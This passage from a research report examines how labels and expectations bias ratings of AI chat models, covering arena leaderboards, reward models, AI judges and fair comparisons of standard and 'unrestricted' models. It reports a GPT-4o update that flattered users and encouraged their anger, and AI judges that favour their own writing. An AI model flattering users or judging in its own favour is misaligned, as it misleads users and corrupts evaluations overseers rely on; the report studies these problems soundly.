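| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not significant, but the other two were. Keeman and Keeman argue that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its best moments and forgot the rest.

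The evidence for this is thin. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better model to stand out. The judge was a product sold by the first author's company, and the study did not compare its scores with human experts' scores. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the GPT-5 that users complained about. The researchers' explanation based on memorable moments also fits poorly with the response to o4-mini, whose empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, yet nobody campaigned to save it. The researchers reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini.

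Blinded human evaluators noticed that GPT-4o sounded warmer. A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings well enough to score 9 for empathy and still sound impersonal. Most likely, the AI judge and the users were assessing different things, and "lost its empathy" loosely described a real change in tone.

### Complaints that a model has secretly got worse

With GPT-5, everyone agreed that the model had changed. In other cases the name stays the same, but users suspect that the company has quietly made the model worse, perhaps to save money. A company could do this by quantizing the model (storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs more cheaply), changing its hidden instructions, or sending some requests to a smaller model.

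Users have sometimes been right that something changed. In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that replies about emotional or sensitive subjects seemed to come from another model. 量子位 reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then publicly explained the switching as a safety measure. This was almost an accidental version of the daughter's coffee swap in the first section, except that these users noticed the switch even though the other model's replies were labelled "GPT-4o". However, only those who noticed complained, so the episode doesn't show how many people were fooled. Some may also have checked rather than recognised the style, because since August ChatGPT had let users look up which model had answered.

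Anthropic described a less deliberate case that same month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Users had complained for weeks that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The company found three faults in the systems that ran the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected less than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a later change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand. It also said that its routine tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

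This case shows why a company's failure to find a fault doesn't prove that users imagined it. The faults affected different users at different times, so one person could see a serious decline while another saw none, and an average over all requests would hardly change. Similarly, the fault in Perplexity's service came to light only because a user persisted with the family puzzles.

Other complaints have had less evidence to support them. In the summer of 2023, many users said that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that people notice more flaws as they use a model more heavily. Days later, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The researchers compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had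 fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the prime test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version reliably worked out the answer, so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Much of the code had failed only because the June version added formatting marks around it, which a person would leave out when copying. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can still disrupt people's work. Users had been right that GPT-4 behaved differently, but this evidence didn't show that it had become less capable.

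Chance alone will also produce many sincere complaints. Suppose a model gives a bad reply to one request in ten, at random. Someone who sends it 20 requests a day will average two bad replies a day, but will get five or more on about 4% of days. Among a million such users, around 43,000 will get five or more on any given day, even though the model hasn't changed. If a few hundred of them post about it, each will find plenty of others who noticed the same thing. A rumour that the company has degraded the model gives them an explanation, and may lead other users to notice mistakes they would have ignored.

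People who know AI models well can suspect a hidden change just as ordinary users do. In autumn 2026, Joanne Jang, who had led the OpenAI team responsible for how its models behave, joked on X about whether the company had quantized its newer model Astra, according to 量子位. Jang had left OpenAI in April and was judging from the outside. Her joke is not evidence that the model had changed.

### Whether people notice a changed model

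Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath*, tested directly whether people can detect an unannounced model change. They asked 252 people to do eight searches each with a facial recognition tool to identify faces in American Civil War-era photographs. For each search, the researchers secretly chose between an old and a new recognition model. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model seemed the same as before.

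Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of cases when the model had changed and in 62% of cases when it had not. They made these mistakes even though the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one only 20, and they could see the number of results from both searches when comparing them.

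Participants mostly relied on how accurate each search had seemed. This was a poor guide because nearly every search used a different photograph, and some faces are harder to match than others. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks for a limerick on Monday and a tax calculation on Tuesday can easily conclude that the model has become worse when the second task was just harder. To rule this out, the user would have to save some prompts and send each one several times on different days.

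The participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, without knowing which they were using. So people can respond to a real difference in quality and still not be able to tell when the model changed. Chatbots may be easier to tell apart, because a conversation contains clues such as tone and favourite phrases that a list of photographs lacks. Repeatedly asking participants about changes may also have encouraged false alarms, as a rumour about a secretly degraded model might.

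## How expectations enter the votes and ratings used to rank and train models

Developers use people's votes and ratings to rank AI models and to train new ones. If a model gets extra votes because of its name, it can rise on a leaderboard, and later models trained on those votes may learn to imitate whatever its replies had in common. Users' expectations could then change how models behave. Whether this happens depends on what the raters could see and which replies they compared.

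### How votes become scores

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) explains that it treats each AI model as a player and each vote as a match. Every player has a score θ, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

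P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB)

As in the first section, σ turns a number into a probability. The number is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its log-odds are about 0.4. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar leaderboard, counts a tie as half a win for each model.

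Because the gaps between scores add up, the method can also compare models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

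Reward models use the same equation as in the first section, but they score each reply instead of each AI model. A reward model normally receives the prompt and the reply, but not the name of the model that wrote it.

Neither version allows for the influence of a name. We can add a term for it:

P(A beats B) = σ[(θA − θB) + (λA − λB)]

Here λ is the boost a model gets from its label. Suppose an unrestricted model and a standard model are equally good, but λ is 0.4 higher for the label "unrestricted" than for "standard". The unrestricted model will win σ(0.4), or 60%, of the votes, and a leaderboard that does not adjust for labels will put it 70 Elo points ahead.

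The same label could reverse a real difference. If the standard model is better by 0.2, it wins 55% of blind votes against the unrestricted model, but only 45% once voters see the names. Labels matter much less when one model is far ahead, because an extra 0.4 raises a 50% win rate by ten percentage points but a 95% win rate by less than two.

If voters always see a model with its usual label, researchers can estimate only the sum of θ and λ. To separate the two, researchers need votes cast without labels or with the labels swapped.

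### Anonymous arena votes

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a voter who has no idea which models wrote the replies can't favour one by name, and the label term should be zero. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the site also filters out votes in which a reply mentions a model's name.

A model's style can still reveal which model wrote a reply. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained software to recognise the writing of five chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked the models for short replies and to 91.4% when they asked for plain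 text. The developer who compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a public website used both precautions, but they may have hidden the models' identities less well than intended.

Related models were harder to tell apart. When a reply came from one of four sizes of Qwen2.5, the software identified the correct size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An abliterated model and its original might be even harder to tell apart, at least until the original refuses a request.

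The software learned from 10,000 replies per model, so its success doesn't show how often a human voter can do the same. Some voters probably can, especially if they use one of the models every day, and the site may train them by revealing the names after each vote. But if there are few such voters, their effect will be small. If one voter in ten recognises both models and gives the unrestricted one an advantage of 0.4, while the rest vote blind, two equal models will be about 7 Elo points apart, compared with 70 if every voter did this.

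Voters can also choose a reply for its style without recognizing which model wrote it. By this report's definitions, that is a model effect, because style is part of the output. It becomes a label effect only if voters use the style to guess the model's name and then vote for the name. Arena votes alone aren't enough to tell which effect occurred.

The site's operators have tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once they adjusted for length and formatting. Arena, as the operator is now called, explains that the adjustment adds style to the Bradley–Terry equation:

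P(A beats B) = σ[(θA − θB) + γ(sA − sB)]

Here s measures a feature of each reply, and γ is how much voters value that feature. The original features were length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and how positive a reply sounds. Adjusting for these features can matter a lot for a single model. *VisionArena* (2024) attributes the high rank of InternVL2, an open model that can interpret images, largely to its style.

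The style term has the same form as the label term but is much easier to estimate. One model writes both long and short replies, so analysts can check whether its long ones win more often. When every model always appears under its own name, the name never varies within a model, so no statistical adjustment can remove a label effect from the votes.

Style control can remove some real quality along with the style. If longer replies win partly because they contain more useful information, adjusting for length also discounts that information. Arena warns that its analysis is observational and that positive replies may also tend to be better.

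Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. This is sensible if, as Lambert suggests, users now associate slow replies with careful reasoning, because a delay could then raise voters' expectations even when they can't see the model's name.

### What developers gain from arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data from 2 million Chatbot Arena votes and found problems unrelated to voters' expectations. A few companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

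Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A company could still have kept the higher score and withdrawn the other. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

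Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replied that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. All these gaps are smaller than the 70 points in the label-effect example, though that example assumes every voter sees the names.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of arena data. Increasing its share of the training examples from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. Developers can therefore train a model to do well with a particular set of voters without making it much better in general. The model will learn the voters' good judgments, and may also learn their dislike of refusals and preference for certain styles.

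### Paid annotators

Developers also pay people to compare replies, usually without telling them which model wrote each one. A name they don't know can't sway these annotators, but they still have expectations about what a good answer looks like.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. One possible explanation is that people notice bad grammar at once but need to know or look up the facts to catch a factual error, so a rater who expects careful writers to be accurate may treat polished writing as evidence of accuracy. Another is that raters might care more about good writing than they should. The ratings fit both explanations, but only the first involves an expectancy effect.

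The researchers proposed asking for separate ratings of different qualities instead of one overall score. This made AI judges better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Clearer questions may not help people who can't tell whether an answer is true.

Human raters also reward assertive answers, according to research by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo that Parikh (2026) cites in *How Language Models Learn Taste*. Users often praise unrestricted models for their directness. If raters take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, a blunt model could win blind comparisons without being right more often.

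### Ratings from people who know the model

People who rate replies inside a product know which product they are using, and often which model. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025, ratings like these contributed to a well-known failure in training a chat model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models with several such signals, which score replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The company finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

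OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

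OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its explanation is an informed judgment.

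The episode is good evidence that ratings can push a model towards behaviour that people enjoy at first but that serves them badly. It is not evidence of a label effect. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, so early users probably saw the same name as everyone else. If so, the name could not have favoured the new version, and people were responding to the replies themselves.

Users' expectations about their own ideas, rather than about the model, may also have influenced the ratings. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan they already believe is good may rate a reply that agrees as more perceptive. OpenAI's account fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

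A name matters more when someone compares ratings across products. Suppose 80% of the ratings for a company's "uncensored" chatbot are thumbs-up, compared with 70% for its standard one. The difference could come from the models, the names or the kinds of people who choose each chatbot.

### AI judges and model names

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have an AI model choose the better reply. Hiding model names from an AI judge is easy, but some developers may not do it because they assume the names won't affect software.

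*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* tested that assumption. GPT-4o (called ChatGPT in the study), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts on the same ten titles. All three then judged the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

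The researchers report that false labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The name "Claude" generally helped a post, and the name "Gemini" hurt it. This table shows how often each judge chose its own posts as the best:

| Judge | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as "Gemini") |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as "Gemini") |
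| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as "Claude") |

Gemini chose its own posts far less often when they carried its own name, and most often when they carried Claude's. So the judges did not simply favor their own names, and more likely had picked up the models' reputations from their training text.

The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because the study used only 30 posts and reports no tests of statistical significance. The largest shift described in detail is about 42 points, for Claude's posts under the labels "Claude" and "Gemini". Overall votes changed much more than quality ratings, as they did when people compared identical products labelled "old" and "new".

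Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used labels such as "human" and "AI" instead of model names. They gave two AI judges 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. They gave the two texts in each pair different labels in one round, then swapped the labels in the next.

Their results make it possible to estimate the label term from real data. Let L be the advantage of one label over the other, and let b cover everything else, including any habit of choosing the first text. The log-odds of choosing the first text are b + L in one round and b − L in the other, so L is half the difference:

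| Judge and texts | Labels | First text chosen when it has the first label | First text chosen after the swap | L | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stories | Human or AI | 78% | 62% | 0.39 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human or AI | 83% | 61% | 0.57 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, answers | Human or AI | 45% | 41% | 0.08 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 72% | 42% | 0.63 | 110 |

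The advantage of 0.4 in the earlier example is therefore realistic for an AI judge. The estimates are rough because each percentage comes from only 100 pairs, and the 14-point result could easily be chance. The human label mattered more for stories than for answers, perhaps because a story gives a judge fewer facts to check. Some judges are much more susceptible to labels than these two. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points.

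### Judges that favour their own writing

An AI judge can also favour its own replies when model names are hidden. This is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. If seven other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the model's self-preference is two places.

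Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other models also tended to rank its answers first.

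Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know whose rankings were more accurate. A model might rank its own answers higher because it writes and judges by the same criteria for what a good medical answer contains. That would still be a problem for developers who use one model as the only judge.

When the researchers repeated 200 of the questions with the true names visible, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large effects of names on blog posts, because the two studies measured different things. Ansari and colleagues' measure compares Claude's ranking with the other judges', so it would not change if the name "Claude" raised an answer by the same amount in every judge's ranking. They also showed only true names. Their result is good evidence that self-preference doesn't depend on seeing names, but it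 can't rule out that a name raises an answer's rank with every judge.

Telling a model that it has a particular name can lead it to favour that name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with "GPT" or "Gemini". It showed no significant preference when it wasn't told its name. When it was told that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its matches favoured GPT, compared with fewer than 1% when it was told that it was Gemini. Matching words is very different from judging an essay, but the researchers also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

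Ansari and colleagues instructed their judges to act as expert US physicians. If the instructions didn't also include each judge's own name, the names on the answers may not have shown which were the judge's own. That could be another reason why revealing names made so little difference.

Hiding names may not keep an AI judge from recognizing who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text. It was right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other companies, the models they tested were right at most 35% of the time. A judge that can identify an author when asked may not do so while comparing two replies, but developers can't assume that removing the names removes their influence.

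Evaluators could also disguise the writing. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the replies to remove all stylistic clues could bring it back. They conclude that self-preference operates on several levels of meaning, so hiding the phrases a model uses most addresses only part of it. Using judge models from several companies is a simpler precaution, since their preferences for their own writing may partly balance out.

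### When a label effect reaches the trained model

A label effect in the ratings doesn't always affect training. Suppose a user compares two replies from the same model, both under the name "unrestricted". The label adds the same amount to each:

[r(A) + λ] − [r(B) + λ] = r(A) − r(B)

The label cancels out, so the reward model learns nothing from it. The same is true if a label raises every single-reply rating for one model by the same amount, because the same reply still gets the highest rating. Much of the data that companies collect inside their own products is probably of this kind.

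The cancellation is exact only if the label adds the same amount to both replies' ratings. A label might also change what people look for. Someone who thinks they are testing an unrestricted model may choose the blunter of two replies because they expected bluntness. The same person may choose the more careful reply if they think they are testing a standard model. The label then influences the choice even though both replies share it. This is a plausible inference from the earlier experiments, none of which tested it.

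The risk is greater when people compare different models and can see their names. The reward model receives only the text, so it can link the favoured model's extra votes only to features of that text. If the favoured model has a recognisable style, the reward model can learn to give that style higher scores.

Suppose voters see an unrestricted and a standard model that are equally good, and give the unrestricted one a label advantage of 0.4. They don't care whether a reply is blunt. Suppose also that bluntness is the only feature the reward model can use to predict votes. The value it learns to place on bluntness depends on how closely bluntness goes with the label:

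| Blunt replies from the unrestricted model | Blunt replies from the standard model | Value the reward model places on bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.39 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the reward model learns almost the whole label effect as a preference for bluntness, which no voter had. In the last row, some voters still choose a response for its label, but the reward model can't link those votes to bluntness, so they act as random noise.

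Training can then magnify the preference. In the usual mathematical description, fully training a model against a reward multiplies the odds of a rewarded feature by e^(w/β), where w is how much the feature adds to the reward and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With w = 0.39 and β = 0.2, the odds increase sevenfold, so a model that was blunt in 10% of its replies would become blunt in about 44%. Developers usually stop training before this limit, and a real reward model weighs many features at once, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not a prediction of its size.

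Some evidence suggests that preference training can spread tastes well beyond the examples in the data. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand and to recommend one in each of 42 categories. For running shoes, for example, the models typically named Nike but recommended Brooks. To find out where such preferences came from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training.

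Instruction tuning mostly left the choice of brand unchanged, but preference training made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to pick the brand that most models recommend. Yet in 260,000 pairs of replies used to train one of the models, preferred replies to requests for a recommendation named that brand only three times. The change also appeared outside shopping. When Parikh asked one model to choose a sauce, it picked pesto 27% of the time before preference training and 67% afterwards.

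Parikh suspects that the AI judges that chose the better replies passed on their preferences to the models trained on those choices. GPT-4o rated all the replies for one of these models, Tulu 3, and preference training made Tulu 3 about 8 points more likely to pick the brand GPT-4o favoured. But Parikh tested a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the replies, and had no comparison model trained with a different judge. The shift during preference training is well supported, but Parikh's explanation for it remains a hypothesis.

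Favoring a style in training can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote thousands of replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on them. The models then gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when users stated a false belief. Two models trained to sound cold did about as well as before, or better, so the training process itself did not cause the increase. The models learned from example replies rather than votes, but a reward model that scores warm replies higher could push a chat model in the same direction.

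Researchers have therefore found evidence that labels can change judgments, that models can learn what voters reward, and that a change of style can affect accuracy. None of these studies followed a label effect from the ratings to a trained model. To do so, researchers could have one group of raters compare pairs of replies with true labels, a second compare the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a third compare them without labels, then train a separate model on each group's choices. If the three models differed in style by more than repeated training runs normally do, the labels would be the cause, because all three groups compared the same replies.

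## How to run a fair comparison of a standard and an unrestricted model

None of the experiments so far varied both whether a model was unrestricted and whether people believed it was. Researchers can vary both by showing each model under both names, "standard" and "unrestricted", as in the balanced placebo design, where people receive either a drug or a placebo and are told, truly or falsely, which one it is. Morabito and colleagues came closest when they tested three models from each company under each of three names, but those names indicated different levels of ability.

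### Two models under two labels

Suppose participants rate replies from 1 to 7, and the average ratings are:

| | Labelled "standard" | Labelled "unrestricted" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Unrestricted model | 5.1 | 5.7 |

In an open comparison, people see each model only under its own label. They would rate the standard model 5.0 and the unrestricted one 5.7, a gap of 0.7 points. Comparing these ratings with the other two averages shows that changing the label from "standard" to "unrestricted" adds 0.6 points to either model, while changing the model adds only 0.1 under either label. A user who reported enjoying the unrestricted model more would be telling the truth, but six sevenths of the difference would come from the label.

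In this example, the label effect and the model effect add together. If the unrestricted model had instead averaged 6.1 under its own label, the model effect would have been 0.1 points under the label "standard" and 0.5 under "unrestricted". That difference of 0.4 points would be an interaction. It might arise because people who expect an unrestricted model look for blunt replies, and only the unrestricted model gives them.

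When the label and the model interact, no single number describes how much of the gap comes from the model. The open comparison would now show a gap of 1.1 points. If researchers change the label first, they would attribute 0.6 points to the label and 0.5 to the model, but if they change the model first, they would attribute 1.0 to the label and 0.1 to the model. They should report the model effect under each label instead of choosing one of these splits.

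The four averages also can't show whether the word "unrestricted" raises ratings or the word "standard" lowers them. To find out, researchers need an unlabelled arm, in which people use one of the two models without any description. If the standard model averaged 5.5 in that arm and the unrestricted one 5.6, the label "unrestricted" would raise ratings by only 0.1 points and the label "standard" would lower them by 0.5.

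The full design has six groups because each of the two models is shown under the "standard" label, under the "unrestricted" label, and without a label. Researchers should assign participants to these groups at random and show each person at most one label, because anyone who sees both can guess what the study is about. The descriptions of the two labels should be equally long and equally plain, so that ratings don't differ because one reads like an advertisement.

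The label also has to change what people expect, which the negative description in the letter-recognition experiment failed to do. Morabito and colleagues made participants answer three questions about the model's description before they could continue. This shows that people read the description, but not that they believed it. Von Felten and colleagues recommend measuring expectations directly. In this comparison, participants would read the label and then say how good they expect the replies to be before seeing any of them.

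People who use the standard model under the label "unrestricted" are in a sham condition. Such conditions have been rare in research on how people use computers. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports a search of a large library of computing papers that found 27 on placebo effects. Only four of those compared a working system with a sham one.

### Keeping everything else the same

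The two models should share a base model and differ only in what makes one unrestricted. An abliterated model and the chat model it came from are a good pair. If researchers compared an abliterated model with a larger or newer standard model, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the missing refusals or from the other model's size or training.

Both models also need the same hidden instructions, the same numerical precision and the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. They should run on the same service, because a fault in one service can look like a difference between models, as it did with R1 1776. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations for experiments with human participants, advises researchers to fix the exact version of each model and give every group the same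 interface. The list draws on long experience in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following it improves studies of AI.

A comparison this strict may be less useful to someone choosing between two products, because they will get each company's own settings and hidden instructions and may care about the whole package. Researchers can compare the packages too, but they should then say that they tested two products, not the effect of removing refusals.

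Changing several things at once can spoil a comparison, as a medical study shows. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated AI replies to 25 difficult cases while knowing which AI tool they were using. They later rated replies to 25 other cases without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 both times.

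Knowing the source may still have made a difference, since the two stages also differed in their cases and in who questioned the AI. Physicians questioned it themselves in the open stage, while researchers did it for them in the blinded stage. If physicians like replies more when they have steered the conversation, and less when they know an AI wrote them, the two effects could have cancelled out. Using the same prompts under every label avoids this problem.

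### Choosing prompts and separating refusals

Researchers who write their own prompts may choose ones that favour the result they expect. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues avoided this in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), which compared physicians with ChatGPT 3.5. They used 70 consecutive questions sent to a hospital's medicines advice centre, mostly by doctors, so nobody could pick the easy or awkward ones.

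For chat models, researchers could draw a few hundred prompts at random from chat logs that users have agreed to share. They should finalize the list before anyone sees a reply. Ideally, they would draw one list from general users and another from people who already use unrestricted models, since the two groups probably ask for different things.

Researchers should next find out which prompts the standard model refuses. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so they should send each prompt several times. They can then sort the prompts into those the model always answers, those it always refuses and those it sometimes refuses.

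Researchers should filter by prompt, not by individual reply. If they deleted only the standard model's refusals, that model would be judged on the requests it answered, while the unrestricted model would be judged on all of them, including the most difficult. Removing a prompt for both models means both are judged on the same requests.

The six-group experiment should include only prompts that the standard model always answers, because a refusal from a model labelled "unrestricted" would show participants that the label was false. For the remaining prompts, researchers can report how often each model answers and have raters who don't see the labels judge whether the answers are any good. Researchers will have to decide in advance whether answering a dangerous request counts as a success.

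Separate results let readers work out what the comparison means for them. Someone whose prompts the standard model almost never refuses can look only at the result for answered prompts, while a novelist who gets refusals every day can weight the two results by how often the model refuses their prompts, as in the earlier example of win rates.

Each model should also produce several replies to each prompt, and a computer should pick one at random. If a researcher picks the best reply, the result will partly depend on the researcher's taste.

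### Matching length and format or leaving them alone

Raters may recognise a model by how much it writes. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. The researchers deleted sentences that revealed the AI and shuffled the answers, but the three evaluators still identified ChatGPT's answers 209 times out of 210.

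Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave all the replies in their blinded stage a similar layout, length and style. Matching makes it harder to recognize which model wrote a reply, but it can also remove part of what people like about a model, as in the blind tests of GPT-4o. An editor who shortens a reply to match the others may also improve it. Giving both models the same instruction about length and format is safer.

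Another option is to leave the replies unchanged and adjust for length afterwards. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, did this when diabetes specialists rated answers to patients' questions. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58, and the greater length of the AI's answers did not appear to explain the gap. But a statistical adjustment only deals with the effect of length on ratings, so raters who know that long answers usually come from an AI can still use length to guess the source.

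The best solution is to test both models with and without format limits and compare the results. Half the prompts could include an instruction to answer in about 150 words of plain text. If the unrestricted model wins only without that instruction, either its advantage lies in style or raters are recognising it.

Some replies reveal their source. *MedBot vs RealDoc* excluded four answers in which a model stated that an AI had written them. An unrestricted model's replies might similarly include boasts that it has no filters. Researchers can drop the prompts that produce such replies for both models, but they should report how many they dropped, because frequent boasting is part of what a user would experience.

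### Conversations as well as single replies

Many claims about unrestricted models concern long conversations, so a study of single replies only will not satisfy the people who make those claims. But stored replies let every participant read the same words. In a live conversation, the label can change what a participant types, which changes what the model writes back.

A study can have some participants rate stored replies and others talk to a model for half an hour about something that matters to them. New readers would then rate the transcripts of those conversations without seeing any labels.

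Suppose people who think they have the unrestricted model rate their conversations higher. If the new readers also prefer those transcripts, the label probably changed the conversations themselves, perhaps because participants wrote more openly. If the readers see no difference, the label more likely changed how participants experienced or rated similar conversations. This evidence is only suggestive, because a reader may miss something that mattered to the participant.

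Each transcript needs several readers because readers often disagree about conversations. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculated that five raters for each of 200 conversations would usually be enough to detect even very slight agreement. Useful measurement requires more than slight agreement, but averaging the readers' scores makes the result more reliable. If a single reader's scores have a reliability of 0.3, where 1 is perfect, the average of five readers has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.68.

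### Checking accuracy beside the ratings

People's ratings can miss serious errors. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) concerns advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants rated how confident they felt about following chatbots' answers and how difficult the answers were to follow. Their ratings differed between chatbots, but not significantly between answers experts considered perfect and answers with flaws. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

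Physicians can also misjudge a model's answers. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found no correlation between their physicians' satisfaction with a reply and the accuracy or relevance of the literature it cited. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, a specialist with 23 years' experience found factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers, while a doctor with four years' experience found them in 33%.

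A comparison of standard and unrestricted models should include some questions with known answers. For open-ended replies, experts who don't know which model wrote them can check a sample of the factual claims. Researchers should report accuracy separately from participants' ratings. If participants call the unrestricted model more honest but the experts find that it makes more false statements, averaging the two scores would hide the most important result.

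### Testing whether the blinding worked

Participants in the unlabelled arm can still guess which model they have, so researchers should ask them. A common way to summarise the guesses comes from Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*. For each model separately, the index is:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers

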